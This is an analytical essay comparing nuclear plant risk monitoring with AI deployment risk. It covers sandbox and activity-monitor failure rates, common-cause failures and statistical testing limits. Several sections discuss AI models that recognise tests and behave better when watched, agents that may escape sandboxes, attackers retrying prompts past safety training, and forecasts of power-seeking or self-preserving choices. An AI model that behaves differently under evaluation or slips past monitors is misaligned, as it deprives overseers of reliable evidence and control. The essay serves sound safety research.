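Weglian points out a flaw in setting thresholds as multiples of a plant's baseline risk. A plant that becomes safer also becomes more likely to hit one. With equipment data from before the reforms of the 1990s, NEI's Westinghouse plant would have had a baseline of about one core melt per 10,000 years. That frequency is almost seven times today's baseline, so a configuration that reached it now would turn the display yellow, though it would be no more dangerous than the plant's ordinary condition used to be.

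Many operators are switching to thresholds on the added probability, which avoid this problem, but they have to reset the running total to zero at some point, for example every week. A plant that added just under 1 in 1,000,000 every week would stay green all year, yet its average core damage frequency would be more than four times the Westinghouse baseline. NUMARC 93-01 advises plants that routinely enter the action range to review their total risk, but this plant would never enter it. It would have to rely on the Maintenance Rule's separate performance targets for individual components to detect the problem.

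The added probability also determines the *allowed configuration time*, the longest that a plant may stay in a configuration. Under an NRC programme that Weglian describes, operators can use this time to keep a component out of service for longer than the technical specifications normally permit, without asking the agency first. They must act to control the risk once the added probability reaches 1 in 1,000,000, and return the component to service before the probability reaches 1 in 100,000. A configuration that adds 1 in 2,000 a year could last about a week. One that adds 1 in 20,000 a year could last 73 days, but a fixed limit caps the time at 30 days.

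### One maintenance decision

Moreno and colleagues, who work for the reactor supplier Westinghouse, describe how a US plant with two reactors handled a request to service two pumps. One was an auxiliary feedwater pump, which helps remove heat from the reactor when the normal water supply fails. The other was a component cooling water pump, which cools other equipment. The draft schedule had both pumps out of service at the same time.

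Scheduling at this plant begins eight weeks before the work. Four weeks before the work, a coordinator enters the planned outages in the risk monitor. The monitor rated taking the two pumps out of service together as yellow. The plant permits yellow configurations but avoids them where it can. The two jobs didn't need to overlap, so the plant scheduled them one after the other, and both periods were rated green.

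A week before the work, a risk analyst looks for jobs that the coordinator may have missed. The analyst also checks for switchyard work that could cut off outside power, and for effects on the other reactor, since the two reactors' models are not linked. The director of work management then challenges the schedule before approving it, and the control room staff review the risk again at the start of each shift.

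If the jobs had needed to overlap, the senior reactor operator would have announced the yellow state over the plant's loudspeakers. Depending on the size of the increase, staff would also have put signs and barriers around the remaining equipment so that nobody disabled it by accident. NUMARC 93-01 lists further measures, such as having spare parts ready, working around the clock, and postponing other jobs near the backup equipment. Under that guideline, plants aren't expected to calculate how much these measures help, so the display may stay yellow while the true risk falls by an unknown amount.

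Separating two outages helps most when the components back each other up. In the AI company's example, a day without the sandbox followed by a day without the activity monitor would add 0.01 expected harmful events, while a single day without both would add 0.066. If the two components protected against unrelated accidents, separating the outages would lower the peak risk but not the total. Moreno and colleagues give only the colours, so it is unclear how much risk the new schedule avoided.

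### Where fixed rules and judgement override the figure

The NRC calls a decision *risk-based* if it follows from the numerical result alone, and *risk-informed* if the people making it weigh that result together with other considerations, such as defence in depth and safety margins. The agency aims for risk-informed decisions. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) contrasts these with deterministic regulation, which assesses safety without considering how probable an event is.

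The fixed limit of 30 days is one case where a rule overrides the calculation. Another arises when the technical specifications and the risk monitor classify a component differently. A pump that staff have switched off for a test may be inoperable under the specifications, but the risk monitor can still count it as available if an operator could restore it with a few simple steps from a written procedure, without diagnosis or repair. The risk state may then remain green, but the time limit in the specifications still applies.

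Staff have to use judgement for whatever the model leaves out or handles badly. The risk monitor at Moreno and colleagues' plant doesn't model external hazards such as floods, and it treats fire only qualitatively. NUMARC 93-01 recommends the qualitative approach to fire for many plants, because their fire analyses don't produce figures comparable with the rest of the model. When a reactor is shut down, staff at this plant stop relying on core damage frequency and instead count the remaining layers of protection for each safety function and consider how soon the cooling water would boil.

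The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, argues that the risk assessments assume plants always meet their safety requirements, although plants report more than a thousand violations a year. The Nuclear Energy Institute agrees that the models assume full compliance, but describes the result as the risk that remains once a plant meets the regulations. That definition is reasonable, but someone deciding whether to keep a plant running needs to know the actual risk, including the effects of violations that nobody has found or entered in the model. An AI company would have the same problem if its risk model assumed that a sandbox matched its documentation and it did not.

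### Evidence that the practice helps

There is good evidence that plants adopted the practice and gained flexibility from it. NEI reports that the average refuelling shutdown is now a third as long as in the 1990s, and that US reactors have produced over 90% of their maximum output for two decades. This is partly because plants now do more maintenance while running, which the Maintenance Rule supported. Weglian also credits the rule and this change with more reliable equipment and fewer unplanned outages, but he gives no data, and he manages one of the risk monitors on the market.

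The evidence for improved safety is weaker. NEI used the NRC's risk models for six types of reactor to compare recent data with data from before the industry's risk-informed reforms. Core damage frequency fell by a factor of 4.3 on average, with a range from 2.7 to 6.8. Because NEI used the same models for both periods, changes in the models can't explain the fall. But the frequencies are calculated rather than observed, and NEI names many possible causes, including stronger safety culture and industry-wide inspections. It had no comparison group of plants that kept to the old rules.

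NEI's breakdown of the improvement is weak evidence for configuration management in particular. Events that could start an accident became three times rarer, and components became about twice as reliable. Components spent slightly more time out of service for tests and maintenance, mainly because the reforms allowed longer outages and more maintenance during operation. This reduced the improvement from components from a factor of 2.1 to 1.9. However, the study only changed the average data for each component, so it could not detect whether staff got better at avoiding dangerous combinations of outages, which is the main purpose of a risk monitor.

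The timing of the improvement raises a similar doubt. NEI's chart shows 285 unplanned reactor trips (sudden shutdowns) in 1988 and 48 in 2019. By 1999, when the NRC added the requirement to assess risk before maintenance, the number had already fallen to about 100. More than three-quarters of the fall therefore came before the requirement could have had any effect, although earlier parts of the Maintenance Rule may have contributed.

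EPRI's *Assessing Nuclear Power Plant Risk Management Effectiveness* (2004) describes a project that tried to assess plants' risk management directly. The project matched risk-management activities to a plant's existing processes and developed detailed questions for judging how well the plant carried out those activities. It could demonstrate the safety benefits only "in a qualitative manner", and its trial at one plant was too limited to validate the questions fully. A good score would indicate that a plant follows the recommended practices, but not that they prevent accidents.

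Accident records can't fill this gap, because core melts are too rare. The average core damage frequency of NEI's six reactors fell from about 1 in 19,000 a year to 1 in 89,000. For a fleet of 100 such reactors running for 20 years, the expected number of core melts is 0.10 at the old frequency and 0.02 at the new one. Zero is the most likely number in both cases, so two decades without a core melt would hardly distinguish between them. The calculated frequencies are also uncertain. In its study of severe accidents at US plants, the NRC advises caution about any core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 a year, and two of NEI's six recent figures are lower than that.

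Records of less serious events would be a better test. Researchers could compare similar plants with and without a risk monitor and count how often each entered a dangerous configuration. Neither NEI nor EPRI did this, and it would be difficult now that every US plant has to assess its configurations. The evidence for risk monitors therefore consists mostly of examples like the two pumps, where the calculation identified a bad combination that was easy to avoid. Such examples are a good reason to use a monitor for comparing configurations, but they are much weaker evidence that a plant, or an AI company, will have fewer accidents if it acts on a numerical threshold.

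### Digital equipment and the missing denominator

Risk models of pumps and valves draw on decades of failure data. Plants increasingly use digital equipment to monitor and control their systems, and its failure record is a better guide to how reliable an AI company could expect a sandbox or an activity monitor to be. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) examined whether this record can supply failure rates. Liu and Ma work at Idaho National Laboratory, and Lane works at the NRC, which sponsored the study.

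The researchers used two sources. The first was the NRC's database of licensee event reports, which plants must file for safety-significant events. A keyword search of the 1,580 reports from 2016 to 2023 produced 206 candidates, and the researchers read these and confirmed 43 as digital failures. Of those, 23 involved hardware and 20 involved software. Digital failures caused 19 unexpected reactor trips, about 5.6% of all such trips in the period.

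The second source was an industry database that also includes minor problems. The researchers started with 2,104 events from 1997 to 2023 and identified 636 as possible digital failures. Of these, 489 involved hardware and 178 involved software, with 31 events in both groups. The cause was unknown in 433 of the hardware events and 109 of the software events. Over half of the 636 events affected either radiation monitors or the plant's process computers. Liu and colleagues caution that frequent failures are not necessarily dangerous, since many of these systems only display or record information.

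Both counts depend on the researchers' judgement about borderline cases, and the paper gives no measure of how often two reviewers agreed. A count of failures alone also does not give a failure rate. For a component that runs continuously, the rate is failures divided by total running hours. For one that operates only when needed, the probability of failure on demand is failures divided by the number of demands. Neither database consistently records hours, demands or the number of devices in service.

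If all 20 software-related events in the licensee reports involved one type of controller, and plants had 1,000 of them running for the full eight years, the failure rate would be about one per 3.5 million hours. With only 100 running, it would be about one per 350,000 hours, and the databases are consistent with either rate. The number of failures is also probably too low, because plants file licensee reports only for events that meet a reporting threshold, and a keyword search can miss some of those.

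Trends are ambiguous for the same reason. Digital failures rose from 1.37% of licensee reports in 2016 to 5.56% in 2023, which could mean that digital equipment became less reliable, that plants installed more of it, or that other reportable events became rarer. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without knowing how much digital equipment was in use.

The records are still useful for building a model's structure. They contain recurring failure modes, such as lockups, lost communication and incorrect output, which analysts can add to a fault tree. But the records can't supply the probabilities of these failures, so analysts who need a probability for software failure often have to rely on expert judgement.

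Liu and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of digital common-cause failure. In an *internal* failure, redundant digital components fail together, for example because two processors run the same faulty program. In an *external* failure, a single digital failure disrupts several other components, systems or operator actions. Internal failures resemble the clogging of two identical pumps, so analysts might represent them by assuming that some fraction of failures affects both components. For external failures, analysts should instead trace the connections and put the digital failure into the fault tree wherever it has an effect, because the affected components may have nothing in common except their connection to the same device.

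Both kinds of common-cause failure could happen in an AI deployment. Two activity monitors built on the same AI model might miss the same harmful action, which would be an internal common-cause failure. The bad settings file that opens the sandbox and silences the activity monitor is closer to an external one. Engineers can find the external kind by mapping what each settings file controls, but they would have to test the two monitors together to learn how often both miss the same action.

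### Known components, periodic tests and a stable design

Risk monitors work in nuclear plants partly because staff know what the components are. NUMARC 93-01 requires the risk model to match the plant as built, including the connections between its systems, closely enough that any differences don't make the assessment wrong. At Moreno and colleagues' plant, risk analysts review changes to equipment and procedures to see whether the model needs updating. An AI company could keep a similar register of its sandboxes, access limits and activity monitors, but not of the AI model itself. The company can record which version is running but, as Jackson and colleagues argue, can't list most of the ways that version might fail.

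Plants also test their safeguards on a schedule. A test can reveal a hidden fault, and each one adds to the count of demands, which the digital records lack. Under NUMARC 93-01, a troublesome component can return to normal oversight after acceptable performance over three successive test periods of no more than six months each, or after a technical assessment that the cause is known and corrected. An AI company could adopt a similar rule for resuming a deployment after a pause.

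Software safeguards might be easier to test than pumps. In a day, engineers could attempt thousands of forbidden connections from inside a sandbox, or insert imitation attacks and count how many the activity monitor misses. They could soon estimate a failure probability from a known number of trials. But these tests may be less representative than pump tests, because a pump does much the same work in a test as in an accident, while an AI agent's real attempts may look nothing like the imitations.

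The last condition is a stable design. A pump's failure record from ten years ago is still informative if the plant has the same pump and uses it in the same way. Much of an AI company's record may become uninformative with each new version of the model. That can include the record of an unchanged sandbox, because the new version may be better at escaping it.

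## What test results show about software and AI models

Even if an AI company's sandbox blocks thousands of forbidden connections in tests, the company still has to work out how low a failure probability those results support and whether that probability would hold in real use.

### Why software can have a failure probability

Software doesn't wear out as a pump does, so its failures come from design faults. If the sandbox's only bug is that it lets through connections to addresses written in an unusual format, it will let through every such connection and no others. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) describe the view that software reliability is in this sense meaningless, since a program is either correct or incorrect.

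They reply that chance enters through the inputs. If one attempt in 500 uses the unusual format, the sandbox has a probability of failure on demand of 0.002. This probability depends on the *operational profile*, the distribution of inputs that a system meets in real use. If the agent starts using the format in one attempt in 50, the probability rises to 0.02 without any change to the sandbox.

An engineer who knew about the bug and the profile could calculate these figures exactly, but would presumably fix the bug. In practice nobody knows which bugs remain, so an estimate must also account for that uncertainty. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* separates the *aleatory* probability, which is the system's true and generally unknown chance of failing, from the *epistemic* probability, which reflects what an assessor can know from the evidence.

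The NRC's *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013) describes an expert panel that reached a similar position. The panel called software failure "basically a deterministic process" that people model with probabilities because they don't know all the variables behind it. It agreed that software failure rates are meaningful and can be included in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). That seems right, but a rate that holds for one use of a program can be badly wrong for another.

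### How many failure-free tests a claim needs

Suppose each test uses an input drawn at random from the operational profile, and the sandbox fails each test independently with probability p. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, the engineers need enough tests that a sandbox with exactly that probability would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

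(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05.

| Claimed failure probability | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| Below 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A good approximation is 3/p tests for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%.

The 95% describes how reliably the test catches sandboxes that miss the target, not the chance that a sandbox that passes meets it. Suppose 99 out of 100 sandboxes miss the target with a failure probability of 0.001, and the last one is perfect. About five of the 99 will pass all 2,995 tests, as will the perfect one, so about five of the six sandboxes that pass miss the target.

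The test also rejects many good sandboxes. One with a failure probability of 0.0005, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. To have a 90% chance, a sandbox needs a failure probability of about 0.000035. The company could instead plan a longer test that tolerates one failure, which takes about 4,740 tests to support the same claim. But after a failure the engineers will want to fix the bug, and the earlier tests will have been run on the old version of the program.

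### Why prior beliefs matter when failures are rare

To state how probable it is that this particular sandbox is good enough, the engineers need a *prior*, a distribution that describes what they believed about the failure probability before testing. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the test results. Two common priors are meant to express ignorance. The uniform prior treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 1. After n tests with x failures, the mean estimates are:

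- Uniform prior: (x + 1) / (n + 2)
- Jeffreys prior: (x + 0.5) / (n + 1)

After 1,000 failure-free tests, the uniform prior gives a mean failure probability of about 0.001 and the Jeffreys prior gives about 0.0005. If the sandbox had failed 50 of the 1,000 tests, the means would be 0.0509 and 0.0504. The choice of prior makes little difference when there are many failures, but it changes the estimate by a factor of two when there are none.

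The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both meant to represent knowing nothing, but the twofold difference between their estimates can change a pause decision. Suppose the company's activity monitor is down, the agent makes two harmful attempts a month, and the sandbox has passed 1,000 tests. The expected number of harmful events is 0.002 a month under the uniform prior and 0.001 under the Jeffreys prior. If a harmful event costs $3 billion and a pause costs $5 million a month, the break-even rate is 0.0017 events a month, so the company should pause under the uniform prior and continue under the Jeffreys prior.

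Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use another ignorance prior, for software that runs continuously. Under this prior, software that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. After such a short test, an assessor can put the median time to failure at a million hours only by essentially believing that figure beforehand, in which case the test has contributed very little.

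### Why testing cannot demonstrate extremely low failure rates

Regulators require some aircraft systems to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A single machine with exactly that failure rate would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before it failed. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, testers would have to run the machine for three times as long without a failure.

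Even when many copies are tested at once, showing that a system is extremely reliable can take centuries. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies under test, the first failure would take 114 years on average. In one of their examples, keeping the risks of wrongly accepting or rejecting a system reasonably low requires testing until the third failure, which would take 342 years on average.

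Developers can instead remove bugs as they find them and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. Even if the first program handled only one input a minute, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 17 bugs to reach a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Finding the last of these bugs would take 42 years of testing at 1,000 times the operating speed.

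Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in the test record of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and each matters less. Running several versions of a program together could reach very low failure rates if the versions failed independently, but proving their independence would take just as much testing.

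These arguments still hold, but they concern failure rates far lower than a typical sandbox needs. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for UK nuclear plants didn't allow analysts to assume a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. About 30,000 failure-free tests would support that figure, and an automated tester running one per second would finish in under nine hours.

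The amount of testing required again becomes a limit when a failure would be catastrophic and the system is in constant use. To show with 95% confidence that its AI model will cause a catastrophe less than once in ten years, a company would need to run test queries equal to about 30 years of the model's normal traffic without a single catastrophe.

### What conservative Bayesian inference adds

The main later reply to these arguments is *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires only a partial belief from the assessor instead of a complete prior. The assessor might be 90% sure that the sandbox's failure probability is at most 0.0001, but have no view on how to spread the other 10%. Of all the priors that fit this belief, the method uses the one that gives the worst result.

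Before any tests, the worst prior places the 10% on a sandbox that always fails, so the mean failure probability is about 0.1. After 1,000 failure-free tests, that possibility has gone. A sandbox that fails often would have failed during the tests, and one that hardly ever fails adds little risk, so the worst place for the 10% is now at a failure probability of about 0.00114. Such a sandbox passes all the tests 32% of the time, while one at 0.0001 passes 90% of the time. Weighting the two possibilities accordingly gives the worst-case mean:

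(0.9 × 0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.32 × 0.00114) / (0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.32) ≈ 0.00014

This is roughly four to seven times lower than the means from the two ignorance priors. Further failure-free tests lower the worst case only slightly. After 10,000 of them it is still just above 0.0001, because the stated belief allows for a sandbox with exactly that failure probability.

The result depends on the assessor's 90% confidence, which needs a basis, such as an expert's view of how carefully the developers worked. If the assessor is only 50% sure, the worst-case mean after 1,000 tests is 0.00038. The method's advantage is that critics can see this belief and challenge it. But the method is conservative only about what the assessor left unstated, so it gives no protection if the 90% is too optimistic or if the tests differ from real use.

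For a small, simple program, an assessor might be able to defend a 90% belief that it contains no dangerous bugs. The worst-case mean is then about 0.04/n after n failure-free tests. Reaching a mean of one failure in a billion hours would take about 39 million hours of testing instead of a billion, which is still about 4,500 years on one machine. It is hard to imagine anyone defending a 90% belief that an AI model never misbehaves, so the method is more promising for the sandbox than for the model.

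### Forecasting rare behaviour in AI models

An AI model can give different answers to the same query because it usually picks each word partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small, safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random choices, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

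Another AI model judged whether each of the 10,000 answers to each request was harmful, so even rare mistakes could distort the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer by mistake for 63% of the requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge is much more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. The experiment gives good reason to distrust a safety test that samples each request once, although the exact percentages are less certain.

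To avoid generating so many answers, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as one hundredth of an occurrence. This technique, called *importance sampling*, used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling and produced matching estimates. It requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers often couldn't use it.

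A developer also has to allow for queries that nobody has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate from the worst queries in a small test to the worst query in a much larger deployment. To do this, they transform the ten highest probabilities so that extreme values should fall on a straight line, then fit a line to them.

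In this method, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if it keeps shrinking at that rate, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 0.002 and the worst of 100,000 about 0.017. If the second measurement had been 10^−4.5 instead, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about 0.003, almost six times lower.

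Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the value for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The queries requested information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Their method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But many of the true values were tiny, so even large relative errors were less than 0.02 in absolute terms.

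Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key terms. The average error was only a factor of 1.5. They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. The errors were again small, but the researchers acknowledge that such answers might not reflect how the model acts in open-ended situations.

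They suggest using the forecasts to estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. This is similar to what a risk monitor does, and the company could pause when the forecast reached a set limit. But they didn't test this use. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, so forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones, a factor of a million, would go far beyond the evidence.

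Later work has extended the approach. Angell and colleagues found that they could use their harm estimates for tested queries to predict the average and worst-case harm on unseen ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes fine-tuning AI agents so that a small set of tasks is enough to forecast their worst behaviour. This could make forecasts more useful, but only if the agent stays predictable on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

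Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviours in stages. A program generates random prompts, keeps those with the worst responses, and searches around them for worse ones. If one prompt in ten passes each stage, four stages reach a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations to measure wasteful behaviours, such as extremely long answers, in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They warn that the results depend on how the program generates prompts, so they are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The figures are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

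### Forecasts based on real conversations

OpenAI has tried to bring its tests closer to the operational profile. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which researchers take conversations from an earlier deployment, remove identifying details, and have a new model write the next response. They count how often the new model misbehaves and use this as a forecast, which they can check after release.

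The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the study used about 1.3 million conversations and covered four models. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing any data from real use, so they could not adjust the method to fit the outcome. The Daily Pac's blog post *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the median error across the study was a factor of 1.5, but some forecasts were off by a factor of about ten.

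A median error of 1.5 would be precise enough for many decisions about restricting a deployment, but it gives little information about behaviours too rare to appear in the sample. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had tested one model and none had shown a certain behaviour, the upper limit on its rate at 95% confidence would be about 2.3 per million. At that rate, a model that answers a billion queries a day could show the behaviour about 2,300 times a day.

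### Attackers and changing uses

All of these methods assume that the test inputs resemble real ones. Attackers break this assumption because they look for inputs that cause failures. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt to the model's responses. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude, so someone who tries many wordings may soon find one much more likely to get a harmful answer than any in the tests.

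The zero-failure formula also gives an attacker's chance of success. If a prompt gets past a model's safety training once in 1,000 tries, somebody who sends it 2,995 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Other people can then copy the prompt, and it becomes far more common in real use than it was in the tests. For deliberate attacks, the time skilled testers need to find a working attack may therefore be more informative than a failure probability.

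The operational profile also changes as ordinary users find new tasks for a model. Suppose the company's agent misbehaves in 0.01% of document-editing tasks and 1% of server-administration tasks. If 1% of its tasks are server administration and the rest are document editing, it misbehaves in about 0.02% of all tasks. If server administration grows to 20% of its tasks, the overall rate rises about tenfold, even though the agent is the same.

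Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to calculate software's reliability in one environment from tests in another. The NRC's approach for reactor protection software avoids this problem by using a separate operational profile for each accident scenario. The AI company could similarly estimate a rate for each type of task, and its risk monitor could combine the rates according to the current mix of work. This would account for changes in the mix, but a new type of task would need its own tests.

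### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may be able to recognise when it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. If it behaves better when it does, a failure-free test record can be misleading. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Each test is then only a tenth as likely to reveal a failure, so supporting a claim that the failure probability is below 0.001 takes about 30,000 failure-free tests instead of 3,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of failure-free tests can support the claim.

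To make this correction, the company would need to know what share of the tests its model recognises. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes most evaluations as "generally recognizable as tests", so the share could be high. OpenAI says that testing models in contexts like those in deployment seems to reduce the problem significantly, but it is assessing its own method.

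Developers can get some independent evidence by checking their forecasts after release. If a model misbehaved much more in real use than in the simulation, the forecasts would be too low. The reported median error suggests no large gap between simulation and real use for the behaviours OpenAI counted. But a model that misbehaves very rarely, or in ways the graders don't recognise, could pass both the simulation and the later check.

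AI agents are harder to test this way than chat models because they act on files, websites and other software that change as the agents work. Deployment simulation has to reconstruct these surroundings, and its developers describe tool use as the hardest case. An inconsistency, such as the absence of a file the agent created earlier, might change the agent's behaviour and reveal that it is being tested.

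### Long agent runs and new versions

The zero-failure formula assumes that tests are independent, but an agent's separate actions are not. If the company observes 100 runs of 30 actions each without a failure, applying the formula to all 3,000 actions gives an upper limit of about 0.001 on the failure probability at 95% confidence. But if the agent adopts a plan at the start of each run and every later action follows from it, the company has only 100 independent tests, and the upper limit is about 0.03, thirty times higher.

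The failure probability may also change during a run. Butler and Finelli point out that if it does, engineers have to estimate it separately for each stage, with the system in a realistic state for that stage. An agent's behaviour after six hours can depend on everything it has read and done, so hundreds of ten-minute tests may reveal little about how it behaves that late in a run.

After an update, it is unclear how much earlier evidence still counts. Littlewood and Strigini argue that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on the damage, and that developers gain confidence in the fix by running the software for a long time afterwards. They also consider a developer whose past products have all met their targets. With the uniform prior, five successes out of five give the next product a 6/7 chance of success, or about 86%. This estimate is probably too optimistic for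 a new AI model, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

Old results can inform the prior for a new version, but after every update the company should repeat the tests that support its pause decisions. Deployment simulation makes this relatively easy because developers can reuse conversations and graders. Before resuming a paused deployment, the company could run the repaired model on the conversations where the old one misbehaved, and on a large sample of others in case the repair caused a different problem.

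## Experiments on shared failures and on agreement between analysts

A risk model that multiplies the failure probabilities of separate safeguards assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Software engineers have tested that assumption in controlled experiments since the 1980s. A risk model also assumes that another competent team would get similar figures for the same system. Nuclear researchers have tested this by having several teams analyse one system.

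### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *N-version programming*, several people separately write a program to the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and fail independently, at least two will fail on about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a version of the same Pascal program without discussing it. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out shared faults.

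The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed together.

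About half of the faults involved two or more versions. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second possibility. Two of the versions with this fault failed on 231 and 37 inputs, and the 37 were all among the 231. The students hadn't copied from each other, but some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. The common faults that the researchers first examined all involved versions from both universities.

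### How hard inputs make programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain such results with a simple model. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write that fail on input x. If two programs are chosen at random, then on average over the inputs:

- One program fails with probability E[θ].
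- Both fail with probability E[θ²], which equals E[θ]² plus the variance of θ.

Independence would give E[θ]² alone, so it holds only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard.

Suppose 99% of inputs never cause a failure and the other 1% each have a 50% chance of making any given program fail. One program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Two programs written without any copying fail together on 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25% of inputs. If their failures were independent, the rate would be 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025%, which is 100 times lower.

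A majority vote wouldn't help in this example. On a hard input, each of three programs has an even chance of failing, so there is also an even chance that at least two of them fail. The vote therefore fails on 0.5% of inputs, the same as one program. If 60% of programs failed on each hard input, the vote would fail more often than one program.

Eckhardt and Lee also considered a milder case in which no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. Using five versions instead of one then lowers the failure probability by about two orders of magnitude, compared with more than five orders of magnitude if the versions failed independently. They invented this distribution of difficulty because nobody had measured a real one, so the size of the gap is only illustrative.

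The sandbox and activity monitor in the AI company's example do different jobs, but they could also fail on the same hard inputs. The sandbox fails on 1% of harmful attempts and the monitor misses 5%, so both would fail on 0.05% if their failures were independent. But if the sandbox fails only on attempts that use an unusual file format, and the monitor misses half of those, both fail on 0.5% of attempts, ten times as often. Testing each safeguard separately would give the same results in either case. To detect the shared failures, the company would have to send the same attempts through both safeguards and count how often both fail.

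The model describes averages over randomly chosen programs. Two particular programs could fail on entirely different inputs, and would then fail together less often than independent programs would. The model also assumes that the mix of inputs stays fixed. An AI agent that keeps trying until something works would make the hard inputs more common, and neither the model nor the 1986 experiment includes such an agent.

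### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment had not tested the method properly. They argued that the programs were class assignments, the specification was only six pages long, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and nobody had imposed a disciplined development process. Avizienis's group had produced six versions of a flight-control program under stricter rules and found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

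Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answer that the flight-control study counted the wrong thing. Two programs can fail on the same input because of quite different faults, as often happened in their own experiment. A voting system's reliability depends on whether failures coincide, and they found no sign that the flight-control study had tested this. They add that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier experiments for which the Avizienis group had published failure rates.

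The best evidence for Knight and Leveson's 1986 result is a later NASA experiment that ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs. Its results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team. This makes it hard to blame the 1986 result on careless methods. The complaint about scale is fairer, since every program in the dispute was small, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had set.

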